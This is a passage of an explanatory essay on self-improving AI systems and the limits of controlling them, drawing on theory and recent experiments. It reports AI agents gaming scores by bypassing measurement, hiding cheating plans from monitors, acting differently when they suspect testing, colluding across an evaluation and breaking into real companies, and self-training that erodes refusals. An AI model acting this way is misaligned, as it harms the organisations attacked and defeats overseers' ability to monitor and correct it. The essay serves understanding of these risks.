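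The skills were also partly foreseen. Anthropic had been testing its models for hacking ability for years because it expected the ability to grow, and it is unsurprising that a model trained in related skills can hack. The company may not have foreseen how strong the model would be or how soon. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic has not published a list of its training tasks or the forecasts its staff made before testing the model.

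## Systems that modify themselves

People at Anthropic chose the tasks and ran the training that gave Mythos Preview its skills. A self-modifying system makes some of those choices itself, so it can gain an ability through a change that no person proposed.

Self-modifying systems differ greatly in what they change, which might be the experience they learn from, their training data, the code around a model, the model's weights, or a successor that will replace them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as keeping a change that also affects how the system makes the next one. A program that only gets better at chess does not qualify. Systems also differ in the test for whether a change is an improvement, which could be a proof, the rules of a game, a benchmark or the system's own judgment.

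### Proof before every rewrite

The most thorough self-modifying program is theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code and whatever they know about the environment. They also supply a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The second routine then generates possible rewrites and possible proofs about them until it proves that

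expected reward if the machine rewrites itself now > expected reward if it leaves its code as it is

and the machine carries out the rewrite. If it leaves its code alone, it can go on searching, so the proof also has to show that waiting for a better rewrite would not pay. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and resources the machine started with.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some improvements it cannot prove useful, even with unlimited time. In practice it would have to ignore nearly all improvements. For example, an extra tool for running tests would probably help a programming agent, but that depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and nobody can derive the answer from axioms. Schmidhuber replied that where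 there is no proof, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt changes they cannot prove useful, because they can try them and measure the results, and the self-modifying systems that people have built do the same.

### Games against itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) changes much less of itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are worth considering and who is likely to win. A search routine uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search chose and to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this took about nine hours and 44 million games.

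Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero trained without human games. It still found many of the chess openings that people commonly play, though nobody directed it to. Self-play works here because the rules of chess determine who wins, regardless of how the network evaluates a position. If the network overrates a position, it loses the game and training corrects the error.

### Code that trains the next model

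AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, changes programs that people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process in which a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve takes programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It runs and scores the new versions, and adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search does not settle too early on one design. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the programs are search methods for mathematical problems, and the evaluator gives each one a fixed time to find the best construction it can.

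One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a routine for training Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Google DeepMind reported that the routine became 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The overall saving was small because the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. This is a feedback loop from an AI system to its own successor, but a very weak one, because a 100-day training run would finish one day earlier and the resulting model would be no more capable.

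AlphaEvolve also needs a good deal of help. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), expert users spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using it to design safety probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best one available. The researchers typically began with a small run and checked the results on data that AlphaEvolve had not been optimising for. These results lagged behind the scores it had been optimising, a problem those scores alone would not have revealed. The researchers worked out why before starting a larger run.

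### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change, so the agent can modify only the program around it. Each round of the loop then goes like this:

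1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
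5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The last rule mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent scored higher, 38 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so some of its apparent gain applied only to those tasks. Most of the gain was more general, though. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench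 and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at modifying code as well as at solving the tasks. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent, and it also did worse.

The agents had some freedom in how to raise their scores. They learned to replace a short passage of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Nobody had asked for these features, but any experienced programmer would understand them. In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by bypassing the measurement instead of fixing the fault it was assigned.

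The researchers ran everything in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and recorded every change. They found no sign of harmful behaviour. The agents could not change their model, the benchmarks or the rule for choosing parents.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine works only if an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at changing its own code. This is plausible when the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its code. People also wrote the procedure each agent used to decide what to change, and the agents could not alter it.

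In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that modifies the whole program, including itself. This brought no clear benefit over the older system on coding tasks, but it helped more on other tasks. Accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent (confidence interval 59 to 75), compared with 63 per cent for a human-designed agent. The starting score of zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

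A better test is whether skill at improving programs carries over to a new subject. The team took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, and had them improve a program that grades olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the typical score was 63 per cent with the evolved improver and still zero with the original one. Transferring only the improver worked almost as well as transferring the whole program, but transferring only the part that does the task helped little. The evolved improvers had added features nobody requested, including a record of past scores and a memory for plans and lessons. In one entry, an improver recorded that accuracy had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent because an earlier correction had gone too far.

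This is fairly direct evidence that a program can get better at improving programs. But when hyperagents kept modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those with the transferred improver reached 64 per cent and those that started from scratch reached 61, a difference that could easily be chance. If improvements had compounded, the gap should have grown. The researchers point out that higher scores are harder to improve, which may have hidden an advantage. They also write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

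*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors, which change different parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the success of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent builds tools for itself while working on a task. It is unclear how much these systems improve on simpler methods. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic changes to the code around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computing power for each problem. Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain may come from extra computing power, since making several attempts at a task uses more than making one.

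### Safety lost during self-improvement

An agent that improves itself on a benchmark may get worse at things the benchmark does not measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

Researchers compared models before and after self-training to test how changes in weights affected safety. Some had trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. All the models that had trained on data they generated themselves became less safe, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. One agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but did neither afterward.

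Memory had a large effect without any change in the weights. A coding agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, with and without these notes in its prompt.

| Response to requests for malicious code | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

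In the remaining quarter of cases with notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. When the prompt also included an instruction that the notes were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original level.

A simulated customer service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned that refunds bring good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. It had found an easy way to satisfy the measure, much like Wiener's bottle factory. In 40 other cases, the researchers wrote the agent's past experiences by hand, and several leading models followed the misleading lessons more than 60 per cent of the time. They never acted this way without those memories. These cases show that a bad history can easily mislead an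 agent, but they don't measure how often agents would acquire one by themselves.

To test workflow changes, the team let a system rearrange its own steps over 20 rounds to do better on coding tasks. The resulting workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts and chose the best. The selecting step tended to choose detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed was often the most dangerous. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

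The results on tools are weaker evidence of a decline, because careless agents are dangerous whether or not they modify themselves. Agents created and reused tools in unsafe ways in 65.5 per cent of tests on average, but an agent that wrote a new tool for every task might make the same mistakes. When researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of the projects, though a simple warning raised this to 69 per cent.

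In most of these experiments, the agent's score did not reward it for staying safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the score. That might prevent much of the loss of safety, though an agent could learn to game the safety measure too. Shao's team tried retraining for safety afterwards, but it helped only slightly. In one Absolute-Zero model, the share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

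### Training on one's own output

An Absolute-Zero model learns from problems it sets itself, but a computer runs the code to check the answers. If a model learns from its own writing without such a check, the results can be much worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text the previous one had written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

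Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why imitation gives no direction of improvement. Suppose that one model produces text with probabilities *Q*, and its successor, with probabilities *R*, learns to predict that text. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where *H* measures how unpredictable the first model's text is and *D* how far the successor differs from it. The successor can reduce only *D*, which reaches zero when *R* equals *Q*. So the best possible result is an exact copy of the old model.

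Real training uses a limited sample, which makes things worse. A word that makes up 1 per cent of a model's output has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. If the next generation copies only the frequencies in that sample, it will never use the word again. With a sample of *N* words, diversity (the chance that two randomly chosen words differ) falls on average by a factor of

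1 − 1/N

in each generation. When *N* is 100, half the diversity is gone after 69 generations.

This calculation assumes that each generation discards the old data. Developers can keep it, filter the new text or add fresh material, and studies of these methods have found much less damage or none. Zenil and colleagues also think it is too strong to claim that the share of outside data must stay above some minimum. In their simplest model, which ignores sampling error, that share can fall from a half in the first generation to a third, then a quarter, and so on towards zero, and only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 generations. But if the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, half of the original error never disappears.

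### The need for an outside test

Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-improving system needs some test whose result does not depend on its own beliefs, such as the rules of chess or a program that checks mathematical proofs. The test does not have to involve people, and the system can generate nearly all of its training data. AlphaZero and the Darwin Gödel Machine are therefore consistent with their argument.

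The paper's subtitle, "Self-improvement and Singularity Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", makes a broader claim. The paper defines symbolic model synthesis as building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models, which it says a neural network could do. An agent that writes a program and runs it arguably does so already. The paper also says that leading developers are adding such methods to their systems. The mathematics rules out self-improvement by pure imitation, but hardly anyone is trying to build a superintelligence that way, so the result provides little evidence about how near the singularity is.

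A harder problem arises when the test itself has to improve. A fixed chess score is enough to produce a better chess player, but a machine that improved at everything would need new goals and new ways to measure progress. If it judged these only by its own standards, it could mistake agreement with itself for success. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a recent successor, lets agents and their evaluators evolve together, with limits on how quickly the target changes. Scientists also improve their tests by building better instruments and revising their methods, but their results still depend on what the world does. A machine could use experiments in the same way, though it would have to wait for the results.

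Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a different limit in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which depends on introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operations and decide what to change.

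Their argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation that implies a program can obtain its own complete source code and compute with it. They use this to construct a program that simulates and modifies itself, and show that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They believe today's language models have only partial access to their own workings. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models that criticised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse. Those models were much weaker than current ones.

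The theorem shows that a fully introspective program can exist, but not that today's systems need to be like it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that their assessment of current models does not follow from the theorem alone. People have improved language models for years without understanding most of their weights, by changing the data or the training code and testing the result. An AI system could produce a successor in the same way. The lack of a general procedure does not rule this out either. No program can decide for every other program whether it will finish, but programmers can still test the ones they write.

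There is also some evidence for a threshold in the ability of the underlying model. In an earlier system called STOP, a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input. *Dalek* reports that performance rose over successive rounds when the system used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. All the models could read the improver's code, so the difference seems to have come from their ability rather than their access to the code.

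### What people still supply

In each working system, people decide what counts as better, and they also supply much of the machinery.

| System | What it changes | What judges the change | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its network's weights | The rules of the game | The rules, network design and learning method |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people choose | An evaluator | The task, starting program and evaluator |
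| Absolute-Zero | Its model's weights | Running the code | The starting model, type of problem and learning method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around its model | Coding benchmarks | The model, benchmarks and rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | The code around its model, including the improver | Benchmarks in several fields | The model, benchmarks and (in the main experiments) rule for choosing parents |

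People also provide the computers and decide when to stop, but human work limits the speed of a loop only if the loop needs more of it in every round. The designers of AlphaZero supplied the rules once, and the program then played millions of games without their help.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, thinks today's systems still need that repeated help. He told Schlak that people decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the AI is not good enough at judging its own results. He said developers at Anthropic have to check AI-written code line by line. A system that cannot tell whether its last change was good may get stuck after the first round.

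Jeff Clune, who co-wrote both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, is more optimistic. In July 2026 he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. He thinks solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining. He knows these systems unusually well, but he also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build them. The company wants an AI that poses its own research questions, but many of those questions do not yet have a test the AI could use to check its answers.

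## When an unintended ability is beyond control

Nobody at OpenAI meant GPT-2 to translate French, but the ability did not weaken the company's control of the model. The team found the ability with a simple test, and while OpenAI held the only copies, it could have filtered the output, retrained the model or switched it off. Control of this kind means that developers can *find* what a system can do, *limit* its use of an ability, *correct* it when it goes wrong, and *stop* it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly define control as the capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does.

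Programmers can lose most of these powers even over an ability they intended. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He had written it to do that, but it spread much faster than he expected and clogged thousands of machines. He knew what his program could do but could not limit, correct or stop it. A company that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in stages during 2019, voluntarily gives up the same three powers, because it has no access to the copies on other people's computers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system that works as its makers intended can also lead to harm if the person using it wants to hurt someone.

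They describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which widens whenever ability grows faster than control. Control may still hold as the gap widens, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. It can also fail without superintelligence, because a fairly limited system is hard to manage if it runs in many places or makes important decisions.

### No test that works for every program

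*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that nobody can write a program that determines, for every other program, whether it will ever do harm. Such a program would let programmers find any harmful ability.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Turing showed in 1936 to have no general solution. The problem is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a checker always got this right. A programmer could then write a contrary program that asks the checker about itself and does the opposite, running for ever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishing if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker exists. The proof about harm then goes like this:

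1. Suppose a procedure, Harm, always determines correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and never gets that far if T runs for ever.
4. Harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes, for every possible T, which Turing showed to be impossible.

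Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers only behaviour, not features of the code such as its length. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because being superintelligent is such a property. This inference goes too far, because people can recognise an ability in a particular program without a general procedure, as they did with AlphaZero's skill at chess.

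*Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies its proof to a superintelligence by assuming that the system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reply that engineers don't study arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In the same way, engineers have verified particular pieces of complex software, including an operating system. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

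Ordinary software has no general safety test either. In their preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) grant that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that people could be as confident in practice about a superintelligence, because it would adapt as it learned. The theorem does not support that doubt, since it applies equally to the phone.

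One of their own examples, the busy beaver, now supports both sides. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given very small size. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and no one had been able to show whether about forty others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and proved that the best known program was the busy beaver. They did it without a general method, as the Cambridge group would expect. But it took decades of work on programs far simpler than any AI model, so a proof that is possible in principle can still be very hard to find.

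The proof also depends on a strict definition of containment, in which a gatekeeper has to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A gatekeeper that runs only programs it has verified is possible, but it would turn away many harmless and useful ones, which a company in a hurry might not accept. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods could bring the error rate close to zero. Their result limits the ability to detect harmful behaviour in advance, but does not affect the ability to switch a machine off.

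Designing an AI that never runs arbitrary programs looked easier in 2021 than it does now, because coding agents routinely write and run new programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests building AI that always halts, so that a computer could check whether it is aligned, though halting would not make it aligned. A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens already halts. But if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has about 4,700 digits, so nobody will ever check them all.

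In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that even a safety certificate for one halting system covers only that system, which is a problem if the system can modify itself. He applies Rice's theorem to the modification instead of the program, and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself need auditing.

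The Cambridge reply works here too. People need to judge only the modification the system has just made, not every possible one, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that they can in principle verify a fixed, finite system at one moment. The practical rule is therefore to check the system again after every change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reaches the same rule without the theorem. If a system revises the procedure that chooses its future versions, guarantees about the old procedure no longer apply. The rule becomes harder to follow if new versions arrive faster than people can check them.

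### Predicting a better player

Even a person who could examine a system as often as necessary might not foresee what it would do, for the reason Vinge's school gives about Deep Blue's moves. In principle, someone could work through the chess program's calculations on paper, but that would be running the program extremely slowly, and the game would end before they finished.

A highly capable program's results are easier to predict than its exact actions. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. For either player, Yudkowsky could only guess the move that looked best to him, but he would still expect Kasparov to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on LessWrong, explains that as a program gets better, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result.

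That is reassuring only if people know what the program is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its goal, but nobody writes a language model's goals directly. The model that praised tyrants after training on insecure code shows how far the result of training can be from what the trainers intended. An observer who does not know a program's goal cannot predict the outcome, but one who knows that the goal conflicts with people's wishes should expect people to lose.

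A chess program is harmless because it can output only chess moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from a former reference site on AI alignment, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A coding agent outputs software, so its limits have to come from the computer and network around it. The agent could escape those limits by finding a single way out that the engineer who set them overlooked.

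### Vouching for a successor

A machine that designs a more intelligent machine faces the same problem as its own makers. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a report in which Benja Fallenstein and Soares argued that a designer able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. The designer therefore has to approve the design on general grounds, without knowing the particular actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this requirement to any agent that rewrites its own code.

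One natural solution is for the designing machine to build a successor that acts only after proving that the action is safe. The designer then knows that every action will come with a proof, but to conclude that the actions are safe, it also needs the principle that whatever the successor's axioms prove safe is safe. If both machines use the same axioms, the designer has to establish this principle for its own system of proof. It cannot do so in general, because the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove.

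Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S", and suppose the system accepts that if S has a proof, then S is true.

1. If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof. From these two facts it can prove S.
2. So if L has a proof, S has a proof, and by the assumption S is true.
3. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
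4. Since L has a proof, S follows.

Here S can be any statement, including "this action is safe" or "0 = 1". A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove every statement, including false ones. The designer would therefore have to find each safety proof itself, which means foreseeing each action. The designer can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation must then be weaker than the last, and this can continue for only finitely many generations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They found technical ways around it, but one of them makes the agent believe that ordinary set theory is inconsistent.

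The obstacle matters less for machines that do not require certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason in probabilities. They prove, for example, that an agent which chooses its entire policy in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust a later self. Their proof for a more realistic agent must assume that the agent's separate decisions already fit together. They call the results sketches and say they are still far from offering much practical advice.

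A fixed outside check could also avoid the problem. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a self-modifying program to supply a proof with each change, so that people can prove properties of the whole system even though it rewrites itself. If the program that checks the proofs never changes, nobody has to rely on the machine's own assessment of its successor. But the Gödel machine's limitation applies here too, because most useful changes to a language model have no such proof.

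Overcoming the Löbian obstacle would not be enough to keep a self-improving agent under control. Demski and colleagues say that one version of an agent trusts another if it does not want to modify that other version. An agent with a harmful goal could trust its successors perfectly in this sense and pass the goal on unchanged, which would make the goal harder for people to correct.

### Faults that grow over generations

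A developer, or increasingly a model, trains the next version of a language model and measures the result rather than proving anything about it. Experiments are needed to find out whether faults build up across versions, but few studies have followed a model through many updates. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that errors accumulate when later updates build on earlier mistakes, and that an evaluator revised using outputs it chose earlier may reinforce its own blind spots. It adds that studies of emergent misalignment do not by themselves establish such drift across updates.

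*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) comes closer to testing it. In each round, a model learned to answer as it would have with some extra context, such as a harmless remark or friendly feedback. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. The models began by refusing harmful requests or answering them safely, and the feedback never encouraged them to do otherwise. But over the rounds they complied with more and more harmful requests, including some they had not seen in training. In the worst cases, the share they complied with rose from around three in ten to more than nine in ten. A developer who tracked only scores on mathematics and following instructions would have missed the change, because those scores held up.

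The effect appeared in two families of openly available models and was more severe in larger ones, up to 32 billion weights. But the conditions were artificial. The main experiments used only 20 prompts, all harmful requests. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the effect, although specially selected ones did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also report each model at the stage of training where it scored worst on safety, so the figures show the worst drift rather than the usual amount. An instruction to refuse prevented the drift, so developers may be able to steer the process once they know about it. The results still fit the earlier finding that Absolute-Zero models became less safe by training on their own problems.

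A model that configures its successor might also pass on its preferences. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model will regard the successor as another version of itself, which would give it a reason to reproduce itself instead of following the requirements it was given.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues that nobody has a clear way of thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead, which is a different worry from errors passing down the generations. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing security flaws to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

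Conitzer thinks the members of the group were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, still confined mostly to computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and builds robots but reasons in ways people can follow. In the most extreme outcome, AI understands the world through concepts people cannot grasp, and asking them for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Good computer security might be enough to control the first kind, but with the last kind, people could not even describe what to look for. His argument shows that nobody has grounds to call recursive self-improvement safe, though it does not show that it would end badly.

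He also doubts that human approval would mean much. Judges who decide on bail may be reluctant to overrule a computer that labels someone high-risk, even though they know the work well and the program is fairly simple. People would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system that argued for the safety of an even more capable one. They would still have the power to limit such systems, but they might stop using that power.

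### Why control might keep pace

People own the chips, pay for the electricity and decide which tasks a model gets. A company that dislikes what its model does can withdraw the model's permissions, restore an earlier version or cut the power, even without a theory of how intelligence works. This is a considerable advantage as long as the model runs only on the company's own machines, someone notices the problem, and the company is willing to do without the model's work.

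Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can decide how much power to give a system, however intelligent it is. By power they mean the ability to change the world. They see many options between approving every action and not supervising at all, such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-outs. Engineers already use these for other dangerous machinery. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their products under control, and industries where mistakes kill people adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

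Their case is strongest for hospitals, banks and other customers, who can take years to adopt a product. It is weaker for the laboratories, which use new models in their own research before releasing them and have few outsiders telling them to wait.

AI can also help people control AI. AlphaEvolve has already helped design better probes for reading a model's internal activity, and the researchers could check its work on fresh data. This kind of help makes people better at finding problems without requiring them to trust the AI. OpenAI hopes for much more from its automated researcher, and some people at other companies also want AI to take over alignment research. Conitzer welcomes the help but thinks full automation defeats its own purpose, because building the automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people do. They would have to get it right without knowing which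 of his outcomes to prepare for. If developers start recursive self-improvement anyway, he considers an automated alignment process better than nothing. He has the impression that even its keenest supporters do not feel ready.

How much the help can achieve depends on whether people can check the results more easily than produce them. They can do this for a mathematical proof or a tool that detects known faults. The most important claim, that a new model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, is much harder to check.

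### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them, more than to steal the answers.

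OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could hack, so it intended them to have that ability, but it did not intend them to organise themselves or attack a real company. The failure therefore came from an ability that OpenAI knew about and had asked the agents to use, but they used it in a place where OpenAI had not meant them to.

OpenAI's limits on its agents failed first, but its failure to detect what they were doing lasted longer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. Wiener's warning of 1960 describes this quite well, because OpenAI was still able to stop the agents but did not know until then that it needed to.

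According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some as early as April.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call these ordinary security failures. People made mistakes setting up the tests, and better isolation would have prevented much of the harm. Neither superintelligence nor undecidability was involved. But the engineers' task was harder than usual, because a boundary that contains a faulty program may not contain a thousand agents that look for gaps and share what they learn.

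Tests have also caught dangerous behaviour in time. Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the protections against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of fully simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The test revealed this tendency without harming anyone, as such tests should.

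Such tests are still useful, but they are less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects that it is being watched. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said that the situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Reading a model's written reasoning can also become unreliable. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often went on cheating but no longer wrote the plans down.

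Conitzer is not sure that anyone clearly foresaw several of the safety failures of the past two years. Besides the hacking incidents, he mentions models that, after harmless training in reasoning, reason their way out of their safety training. If he is right, developers learned about these problems by staying closely involved, and they would lose that opportunity in a process too fast or too complicated for people to follow.

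### Pausing, and who pauses first

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company suspended outside evaluations of hacking ability and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

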